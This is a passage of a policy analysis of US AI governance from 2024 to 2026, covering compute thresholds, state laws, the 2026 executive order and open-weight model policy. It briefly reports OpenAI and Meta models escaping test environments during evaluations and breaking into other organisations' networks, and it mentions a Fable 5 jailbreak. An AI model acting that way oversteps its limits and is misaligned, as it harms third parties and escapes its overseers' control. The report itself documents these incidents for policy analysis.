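State legislators had meanwhile used the same number. Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in California in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, notes that fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model.

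Because a model had to meet both tests, the cost test would have raised the threshold as computing became cheaper. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then needs about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. If prices fell by a third, the same run would cost about $93 million and the legislation would no longer cover it.

The bill also required a state body, the Government Operations Agency, to set the compute thresholds by regulation from January 2027 and update them each year. If the agency missed that date, the original figures would remain until it acted. It could not change the $100 million cost threshold, apart from an adjustment for inflation. It could therefore have lowered the compute threshold to cover more efficient models, but the bill would still not have covered any model that cost less than $100 million to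 train.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that the central question was whether to regulate according to cost and computation or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He warned that a law limited to the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

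OpenAI had released o1-preview 17 days before the veto. The model supported part of Newsom's argument by showing that a developer could improve a model considerably without a larger main training run. But it was weak evidence about small developers, because it came from one of the richest laboratories, which the bill was likely to cover anyway. DeepSeek-R1, released four months after the veto, fitted his warning better. Doubts about a fixed number also do not by themselves justify rejecting a bill that required an annual update. Large developers and investors had lobbied hard against the bill's duties and liabilities, and this probably influenced the veto more than the threshold did.

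### The two laws that passed

Newsom's later conduct supports the same conclusion. On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, he signed Senate Bill 53, which again uses the 10^26 threshold. A group of experts he convened after the veto had advised that compute works best in combination with other measures. The new law mainly requires companies to publish information and report serious incidents, and it drops the earlier bill's shutdown and audit requirements. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, after agreeing with legislators to amend it to bring it closer to California's law.

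| Measure | Compute test | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | More than 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million |
| SB 53, signed 2025 | More than 10^26, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | More than 10^26 | Compute cost above $100 million |
| RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million |

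The financial test changed more than the compute test did. It moved from training cost to company revenue, so it now exempts small companies rather than models that cost little to train. Under SB 53, a start-up with little revenue that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations does not have to publish a safety framework, but it must still publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents. A company that trains an equally capable model with 5 × 10^25 operations has none of these duties, however large its revenue.

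SB 53 responds most clearly to technical change by counting compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold, though the Commerce Department had proposed much the same in 2024.

California also requires its Department of Technology to review recent evidence by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, and to recommend "whether and how to update" the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department reports to the legislature, which would have to pass an amendment to change them. This is weaker than SB 1047, which would have let an agency change the compute figure directly. But it requires officials to state publicly every year whether the figure still makes sense, which neither the EU's Article 51 nor Biden's order did.

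The instructions for the review may favour keeping a compute threshold. The department must consider whether developers can know before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute meets both criteria better than a test of the finished model. The department must also take account of thresholds in federal law and guidance.

New York's amended duties begin on 1 January 2027, and a new office in its Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Congress could supersede both states' rules. In June 2026, another Pillsbury note (2026) described a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

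### Ball, Transformer and the predictions of 2024

The dispute over SB 1047 produced a clear argument against compute thresholds and a clear argument for them. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argued against them in April 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. Ball later worked in the Trump White House and contributed to its 2025 AI Action Plan, according to the British broadcaster LBC. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer shortly after the veto, defended compute thresholds.

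Ball's main argument is economic. American law regulates banks more strictly as they grow, which works tolerably because banks want to grow. But companies already want to reduce the cost of compute, and a compute threshold gives them another reason to use less. His example was an open model from Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one eighteenth of its parameters. The comparison somewhat overstates the saving in compute, because training compute also depends on the amount of data, and developers often train small models on more of it.

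Ball then described a dilemma for regulators. If they raise the threshold as the frontier advances, it will cover only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller developors soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If they leave it at 10^26, it will eventually cover much of the industry. Ball preferred amending existing law where necessary and developing voluntary testing standards, though he accepted that reporting requirements at the frontier might do some good.

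The newsletter Transformer defended the threshold as a first filter, much as Heim and Koessler had. It focused on "anticipated" risks, meaning risks from abilities that no model yet had. These abilities would probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Regulators could set a threshold between GPT-4 and the expected size of GPT-5, test every model above it, and raise it if they found nothing dangerous. Without such a filter, they would have to test every new model, which few start-ups could afford.

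Writing about o1, Transformer suggested that laws could also count the compute used for reinforcement learning or inference. Alternatively, they could cover any model that matched the abilities of those above the threshold, as some versions of SB 1047 had done. It admitted that the last option was "a bit of a fudge".

Later events, including the early example of DeepSeek-R1, have supported Ball on how fast abilities spread. In an August 2026 letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna described Chinese models as potentially three to six months behind the leading American ones. He cited a joint British and American evaluation of one Chinese model, Kimi K3, which found that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. A threshold that follows the frontier gives regulators a few months' warning at best.

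Ball's other forecast, that a fixed 10^26 threshold would cover much of the industry, has not come true so far. The states' revenue tests limit the fuller duties to a small group of companies. His confidence in the largest developers also looks less justified now. According to a letter from five senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), OpenAI models escaped a test environment during an internal evaluation in July 2026 and broke into another company's network. OpenAI was testing its models, as Ball had expected, but the test caused the incident.

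Transformer was right about where a dangerous ability would first appear. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it withheld from general release because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic is one of the few companies that a compute filter was meant to single out. It has not disclosed how much compute it used to train Mythos, so the case supports the claim about large developers better than the claim about compute.

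The suggested placement of the threshold has held up less well. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it put more effort into the later stages of training. A regulator who set the threshold just below the compute expected for GPT-5 could have missed the model. Counting later training, as California now does, reduces this problem but does not remove it.

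Much of the disagreement arose because Ball and Transformer addressed different questions. Ball considered whether a threshold could contain a dangerous ability, and the spread of capable Chinese models suggests that it could not do so for long. Transformer discussed where to look first, and explicitly set aside whether to raise or lower the threshold later. Where to look first is the more relevant question for a reporting rule like Biden's, which restricted nothing.

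### The federal government returns to frontier models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which asks companies to let the government examine their most capable models before release. It describes the models' new abilities only in general terms, as raising "new national security considerations". Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026), a newsletter article, traces the order to the announcement of Mythos two months earlier. The order's contents fit that account, since they deal almost entirely with cyber security and include a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies would find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

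The order directs agencies to develop classified tests for advanced cyber abilities, and has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide how well a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model". It does not mention training compute. TechTarget (2026) expected the tests to focus on models that can discover and exploit vulnerabilities on their own.

This was one of the three dangers in Biden's definition. His order had also required companies above the threshold to report test results on the discovery of software vulnerabilities. The 2026 order thus returned to part of the old definition and measured it directly, but left out biological weapons and loss of human control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that several of the new order's tasks resemble those of the revoked order, and describes a shift from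 AI safety towards protection against threats such as cyberattacks.

As with any capability threshold, a company cannot calculate in advance whether the order will cover its model, though it can ask. The NSA can revise a classified threshold quickly, but outsiders cannot judge whether a revision follows the evidence. California's Department of Technology must consider federal thresholds in its own review, but may have little to compare if the federal threshold is classified.

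The order's terms reflect the hands-off position. Participation is voluntary, and the section on frontier models states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the administration rejected a draft in May that would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the final order allows up to 30. Even so, the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment.

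### The direction of 12 June

Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

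The government did not publish the letter, so the main first-hand account of its reasons is the *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) by Anthropic, the company it restricted. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that involved asking Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and considered the vulnerabilities minor and ones that other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

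The June order could not have supplied the criterion for the directive, because the agencies still had seven weeks to produce their tests. According to Anthropic, a reported failure of safeguards triggered the directive, which is neither a compute figure nor a measured level of ability. The order's disclaimer about licensing did not prevent the directive, since the disclaimer applies only to its own section.

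Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used such letters for chip sales to China, but never so broadly. The directive also went further than the Diffusion Rule, which the same administration had rejected as burdensome, because that rule controlled the export of model weights but placed no new restrictions on foreigners who used a model through an interface.

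The government may have had other motives. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security reported speculation that the government was singling the company out. The government also held discussions with OpenAI, which limited public access to its new model GPT-5.6 on 26 June. That makes it less likely that hostility to Anthropic was the only motive, though OpenAI received no comparable public order. The Commerce Department allowed trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. The five senators complained that the department had negotiated the outcome out of public view and asked what criteria it uses to impose and lift such restrictions.

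### The August framework and the cost of starting late

The voluntary framework followed in August because the June order had set a 60-day deadline. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported that companies can submit closed models for review on agreed security terms and that the White House does not plan to publish the framework's text. The framework does not cover open models. The Congressional Research Service had already warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part or officials defined covered models too narrowly.

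It is hard to show that the earlier hands-off position delayed the response to Mythos. If the Commerce Department had completed its 2024 rule, any company planning a run above 10^26 would have had to declare it in a quarterly notice and then answer questions about its test results. Officials might have learned of Mythos's abilities sooner, but they had other sources of information. Agreements made in 2024 gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and Anthropic reports that it worked with the government for weeks to test Fable's safeguards. The revocation probably deprived officials of more information about developers without such agreements than about these two companies.

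The position more clearly affected the form of the response. The administration had revoked the reporting order, stopped enforcing the export rule and then ruled out mandatory review in its new framework, so it had no standing procedure for restricting a model that worried it. Its testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also had unstable leadership. According to Khanna's letter, one head lost the post after four days in April, and the next resigned in July after three months. Just Security concluded that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department might be left with only private, one-off directives. The June order does not limit the department's power to issue them, so a company that completes the voluntary review could still receive a letter like the one sent to Anthropic.

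## The United States government's position on open-weight models

The White House left open-weight models out of the August 2026 framework, in keeping with an older position. Federal officials have declined to restrict these models since 2024, though their reasons have changed. The Biden administration thought there was too little evidence to justify restrictions and proposed continued monitoring. The Trump administration made open models a goal of national policy. That policy came under pressure in July 2026, when a Chinese company announced an open-weight model that nearly matched the best American ones.

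### NTIA's plan to monitor open models

In an October 2023 executive order, Biden asked the Commerce Department to report on models whose weights are widely available. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the department's agency for telecommunications and internet policy, collected 332 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. The agency considered restricting the release of weights and accepting or promoting openness, but chose to monitor the models while building the capacity to respond.

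The agency judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that from closed models and other existing technologies. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It also argued that a ban would prevent much of the research needed to settle the question.

Under the plan, the government would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. Officials would keep a portfolio of possible dangers, including unlikely ones. Each entry would have one or more indicators, a threshold for each, and possible responses.

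The most important indicators gave early warning. Closed models usually gain an ability first, so testing them shows what open models will probably be able to do later. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway" and wanted the government to measure it. Restrictions work best during this period, before an open model with the dangerous ability is released.

An appendix shows how a decision might work for one danger, a malicious person using a model to build a weapon. Evaluators would find out how much training a person needs to succeed with the model's help, and how hard the materials are to obtain. The answers lead to a set of options:

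| Source of materials | Average person | Science graduate or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
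| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | No action |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | No action | No action |

In the grid, "models" means restricting weights and closed-model access for particular classes of model, "materials" means controlling the physical ingredients, and "fine-tuning" means controlling how customers retrain closed models on sensitive data. The grid never includes "models" among its suggested responses where only people with doctorates could use the model to build the weapon.

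The design resembles an if-then commitment but is weaker. Crossing a threshold would oblige officials only to consider a response, and the grid was an illustration that experts would have to replace with real thresholds. NTIA also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. It warned that without better monitoring, evidence justifying a restriction might appear only after developers had built or released the dangerous models.

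### Why a release is harder to undo than a delay

A developer can end a delay at any time but cannot take back a release. Hosting sites can delete their copies, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep sharing them. This makes it valuable to wait when tests might reveal a danger. Suppose a developer can publish a model now or test it for *T* months first. Waiting is worthwhile if

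*d × p × m × H > b × T*

Here *p* is the chance that the model is too dangerous to release, *H* is the net harm if it is, and *d* is the chance that the tests would reveal the danger. *b* is the benefit lost for each month of delay, and *m* is the share of the harm that would not happen anyway through other models, which is NTIA's marginal risk expressed as a share.

In an invented example, *p* is 2 per cent, *H* is 10,000, *d* is one half and *m* is 1, so the expected harm avoided is 100. If each month of delay means a loss of 10, three months of testing mean a loss of 30, and the developer should wait. But if a rival is about to publish a similar model and *m* falls to 0.2, the harm avoided is only 20, and the developer should publish at once, even though the release is just as irreversible.

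Restricting the release of model weights can also do lasting harm. NTIA warned that restrictions could push investment and talent to more permissive countries, and neither would necessarily return when the restrictions ended. A government that permits releases can still tighten its rules later, but the new rules will do little about models already in circulation.

### From monitoring to promotion

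President Trump revoked the order behind NTIA's report in January 2025, and six months later his administration adopted the option of promoting openness. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) left the decision to release a model to its developer and called for a "supportive environment for open models". It argued that open models could become global standards in business and research and therefore had "geostrategic value". Its measures included easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics. According to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*, the plan also tasked NTIA with convening meetings to encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models.

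The reasoning fits what had happened since NTIA's report. The Chinese company DeepSeek had published R1's weights in January 2025. The plan's section on open models does not name DeepSeek, so R1's influence on it is an inference. But NTIA had pointed out that the risks would persist if other capable countries did not restrict weights, and R1 showed that a strong open model could come from outside the United States whatever American law required. Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models* reports that start-ups were also building on Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of open models, though larger companies were more hesitant.

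The same facts could support the opposite policy. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the support for open models unexpected, because some officials worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared. R1 was a good reason to think that American restrictions would achieve less, but it was not evidence that more capable open models would be safe, and it could not justify dropping the thresholds meant to detect when they were unsafe.

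Parts of the monitoring plan survived. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the Action Plan called for the government's standards institute to check Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party directives. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of that institute, also tested the models' abilities. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones in performance and security but were contributing to a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models worldwide. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, CAISI later scored DeepSeek's R1 at 16.7 per cent and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released ten months after R1, at 40 per cent, compared with 73.5 per cent for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.

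In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the gap in hacking ability between leading open-weight models and the frontier at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. This gap is in effect NTIA's runway. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that on 70 narrow tests the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was closest to a Claude model released 4.3 months earlier, while on long simulated attacks it was nearly 7 months behind. A four-month runway is about as long as the Commerce Department's reporting rule had been pending when Trump took office.

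The government does not appear to have published a portfolio of the kind NTIA described, so by mid-2026 it had measurements of open models but no stated threshold for reconsidering its policy.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that one independent index ranked K3 third in the world, another ranked it second, and a comparison of web-programming skill ranked it first. Moonshot wrote that K3 still trailed the best closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and so not a neutral judge, suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to the benchmarks in a way that somewhat weakened its general ability.

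Four days before the weights were due, CAISI (2026) and the British institute published the joint assessment of K3's cyberattack abilities that Representative Khanna later cited. In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. In another, they had to break into and take over a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

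| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws that gave full control, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 |

K3 was well behind the closed models but ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of the network attack on average. K3's one complete attack indicates that it can break into a small, poorly defended network by itself once given initial access. However, the simulation had no active defenders, and the testers could run only a few of their usual tests on K3.

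By NTIA's logic, the time to act was the eleven days between the announcement and the publication of the weights. But the government had no authority over a Chinese company's release and could only restrict what Americans did with the model afterwards.

### The restrictions that officials considered

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes four earlier proposals for such restrictions, all from 2025. The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence. It also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains. Security agencies considered an official warning about Chinese laboratories, and the White House considered an order allowing companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.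 Officials who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation stopped all four. Some of them had left by July 2026, and K3 revived the idea.

The new options went further, and included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarising New York Times reporting. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) adds an emergency declaration restricting transactions, a ban on Chinese models in government systems, and warning letters from regulators. It calls using export controls puzzling, since the aim was to limit what American companies could obtain from abroad.

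Officials could also discourage companies from using Chinese models without formally banning them. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* quotes Dean Ball, the critic of compute thresholds, who by then worked for OpenAI, on how this is done: "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off."

### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

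On 24 July, 77 organisations signed a letter against curbs on open weights, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026). Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI models run on, organised the letter. The signatories argued that open models widen access to AI, make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers. They wanted the government to address distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, through targeted legal and commercial measures. Anthropic did not sign. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, notes that OpenAI and Google signed only after coverage had focused on their absence.

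Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He wrote in a statement on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States had and use it for military dominance or repression. Such a government could keep its best model secret, so a rule about published weights would not help. He also feared that criminals or terrorists would use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open weights could increase this danger because nobody can monitor or withdraw them, but a ban that applied to American businesses would miss the people likely to attempt such attacks.

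Amodei asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disputed the letter's assumption that wide access favours defenders. He argued that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years. He wanted tests to settle such questions, and accepted that testing would have to be global and include China.

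He did not say what should happen to a model that failed. If failing a test prevented publication, mandatory testing would in effect ban some open models, but based on evidence about each one. Masnick complained that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that makes open models good. Just Security accused the company of using unproven claims of distillation against its main open competitors, but endorsed its testing proposal and suggested allowing Chinese models into the American market once they passed.

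The letter and the statement both came from companies with money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips if more organisations run their own models, and Anthropic loses customers to free ones. The New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. The report and Amodei's denial can both be true if Anthropic sought measures short of a ban. OpenAI's position was less consistent because it also signed the letter.

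### The settlement on distillation

The administration distinguished between two kinds of distillation, which let it defend open models while threatening Chinese companies. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, praised ordinary distillation as part of open innovation but condemned covert, industrial-scale distillation. He accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model in this way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for such theft.

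The accusation was weakly supported. Moonshot denied it, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that Fable 5 had probably come out too late to influence K3. Ball also doubted that distillation explained K3's performance, although his employer stood to gain from restrictions. Even if true, the accusation concerned how Moonshot had built K3 and had no bearing on how dangerous it was.

The New York Times reported that after the outcry from industry, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. The August framework leaves out open models and, according to Axios, explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict them after their release. Axios also reported that officials were still negotiating separately over Chinese open models.

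In July, Uren wrote that additions to the Entity List seemed certain. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October there had been no additions and no general policy on distillation. In November the Commerce Department restricted foreign companies' remote access to advanced American chips. Overseas data centres serving companies in China and some other countries must now identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). This rule may slow the training of future Chinese models, but it does not affect weights that are already public.

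Days later, Reuters reported that officials were considering a rule requiring American companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. The report, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), describes the rule as a way to discourage reliance on Chinese models without angering industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Two Republican committee chairmen had already opened an investigation and written to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor about their use of Chinese models.

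### Why the government did not restrict open models

Lack of evidence explains the 2024 decision well. NTIA cited it, explained its reasoning and described what might change its position. Lack of evidence is a less convincing explanation for the July 2026 decision. The joint assessment did support waiting, since K3 could not produce the most serious kind of browser attack. But the assessment covered only cyberattacks, not biological weapons, and officials did not publicly cite it as the basis for their decision, talking instead about theft and competition.

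A ban would also have been hard to enforce against attackers, who could download K3 after 27 July and run it on rented or stolen hardware. But most of the measures under discussion targeted cloud providers, federal agencies and ordinary businesses, which usually obey the law. The government could have enforced those measures, so the difficulty of recalling weights does not explain why it held back. Because attackers could still have used the model, the restrictions would have reduced competition from China more than they reduced the risk of attack.

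Companies' reliance on open models best fits the timing of the administration's retreat, which came just after the industry protested. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that the head of a start-up lobby said a ban would be an "existential threat to hundreds of companies". By October, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. Reuters had found in September that a federal website used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations. There were also practical reasons to use these models. When OpenAI's models broke into the network of the AI company Hugging Face in July, American closed models refused to help analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead.

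The extent of this reliance is uncertain. OpenRouter's customers are only part of the market, and Airbnb told Reuters that it mostly uses American models. Officials had rejected restrictions in 2025, when large companies were still hesitant about Chinese models, so a general dislike of regulation probably influenced them before reliance did. Diplomacy may also have contributed, since industry officials expected no harsh measures before the Chinese president's visit in September.

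Commercial opposition and an existing preference for light regulation explain the outcome of July 2026 better than new evidence about risk does. The government may still have been updating on evidence when it yielded to companies that rely on open models, because NTIA had meant to weigh benefits as well as risks, and wide use is evidence of benefit. But that reliance will also make a later restriction more expensive, even if the evidence of danger becomes much stronger. Under NTIA's thresholds, officials would have had to decide, before companies built their products on the models, how much danger would justify that expense.

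## Meta's and OpenAI's reversals on releasing model weights

While the federal government let developers decide whether to release model weights, two of the largest American developers reversed their policies. Meta argued in 2024 that publishing weights was both safer and good for its business. In April 2026 it kept its best model closed, and six months later it published a large model again. OpenAI held back a language model in 2019 for fear of misuse, kept its main models closed for years, and then published two open-weight models in August 2025. Both companies ended up keeping their strongest model closed and publishing a weaker one.

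### What Zuckerberg wrote in 2024

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published the essay *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B. He wrote that Meta was committed to open source AI. Like much of the industry, he used "open source" loosely, to mean that a model's weights are public even if the licence restricts their use.

On safety, Zuckerberg argued that if everyone had access to similar generations of models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to check bad actors who had less. He also expected competition to stay so intense that publishing one model would not give away "a massive advantage over the next best models", according to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*

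Releasing Llama also did not undercut Meta's revenue, because the company did not depend on selling access to its models. Zuckerberg had made this point himself, as Nolan (2025) recalls in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*. Unlike Google, Microsoft and Amazon, Meta had no cloud-computing service. Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta wants an open AI world* notes that an open Llama let Meta partner with cloud providers that could run the model for customers.

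The essay contained few reservations. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta tested its models for serious dangers before release and tried to reduce them, and that people should judge a model's potential for harm against the information anyone could already find through Google. He did not describe a model that Meta would refuse to publish. But in April 2024 he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta had not committed to releasing everything it made, and that it would withhold a model if a qualitative change in its abilities made release irresponsible. He did not say which abilities would count or how Meta would test for them.

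### The closed release of Muse Spark

On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". On an earnings call the same day, he said that his thinking had not particularly changed, because Meta had always published some models and withheld others. But he added that some models were now so large that few outsiders could run them, and he wondered whether publishing them was "primarily helping competitors".

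Zuckerberg's claim of consistency is literally true. In June 2023 Meta withheld Voicebox, a model that generates speech, because of the risk of misuse. The podcast interview also shows that he had kept open the option of withholding models before he needed it. But until 2025 Meta had routinely published its leading language models, and developers had built on them expecting more. His remark about competitors also contradicts his 2024 essay, in which he dismissed that worry.

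Meta's commercial position had worsened in the meantime. Llama 4, released in April 2025, fell well behind its rivals, and Meta spent heavily on a new team, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang. MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* relays reports that the team's first model did worse than competing models on coding, reasoning and writing, and missed its planned March 2026 release. Meta intended to release closed versions first, to manage safety risks and protect the models' specifications, and to publish open versions eventually.

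Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without its weights. The company cited safety concerns, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026). Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* supports those concerns. It found that the model's chemical and biological capabilities probably reached the company's "high risk" level before safeguards, but judged the remaining risk acceptable for use within Meta AI, the company's assistant. That judgement does not apply to published weights, because Meta could not filter requests or stop users from removing the safeguards.

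However, Zuckerberg announced the more cautious policy about nine months before Meta published this assessment, so it may explain why Meta kept this model closed but cannot explain why the policy changed.

The commercial explanation fits both companies. Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset* reports that Meta planned to offer Muse Spark to selected partners through an API. *Life After Llama*, a newsletter article, described this as preparation to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. A company that sells access to its models loses revenue by publishing them, so one of the conditions that had let Meta release weights at little cost in 2024 was disappearing. Commercial interest therefore explains the change of policy better than safety does, though safety may have influenced the decision on Muse Spark itself.

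### The return to open weights

Meta changed course again on 10 August 2026. It published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that can run on a personal computer, and promised the weights of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) points out that Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights only five days earlier.

In his essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published the same day, Zuckerberg rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. He told Axios in an interview (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing.

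This was close to his 2024 argument, but it did not answer the safety concern he had raised in 2025. The evidence about Meta's own models had become less reassuring since April. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) could not rule out high risk in either cybersecurity or chemistry and biology before safeguards were applied. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), Meta disclosed on 5 August that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the public internet during a test of its hacking abilities and broken into another organisation's systems. Five days later the company promised to publish the weights of the next version.

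Strong open models from Chinese companies, including Kimi K3, did strengthen the case for release, because another open model would add less risk than it would have a year earlier. Lambert (2026) writes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without two American releases that October, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

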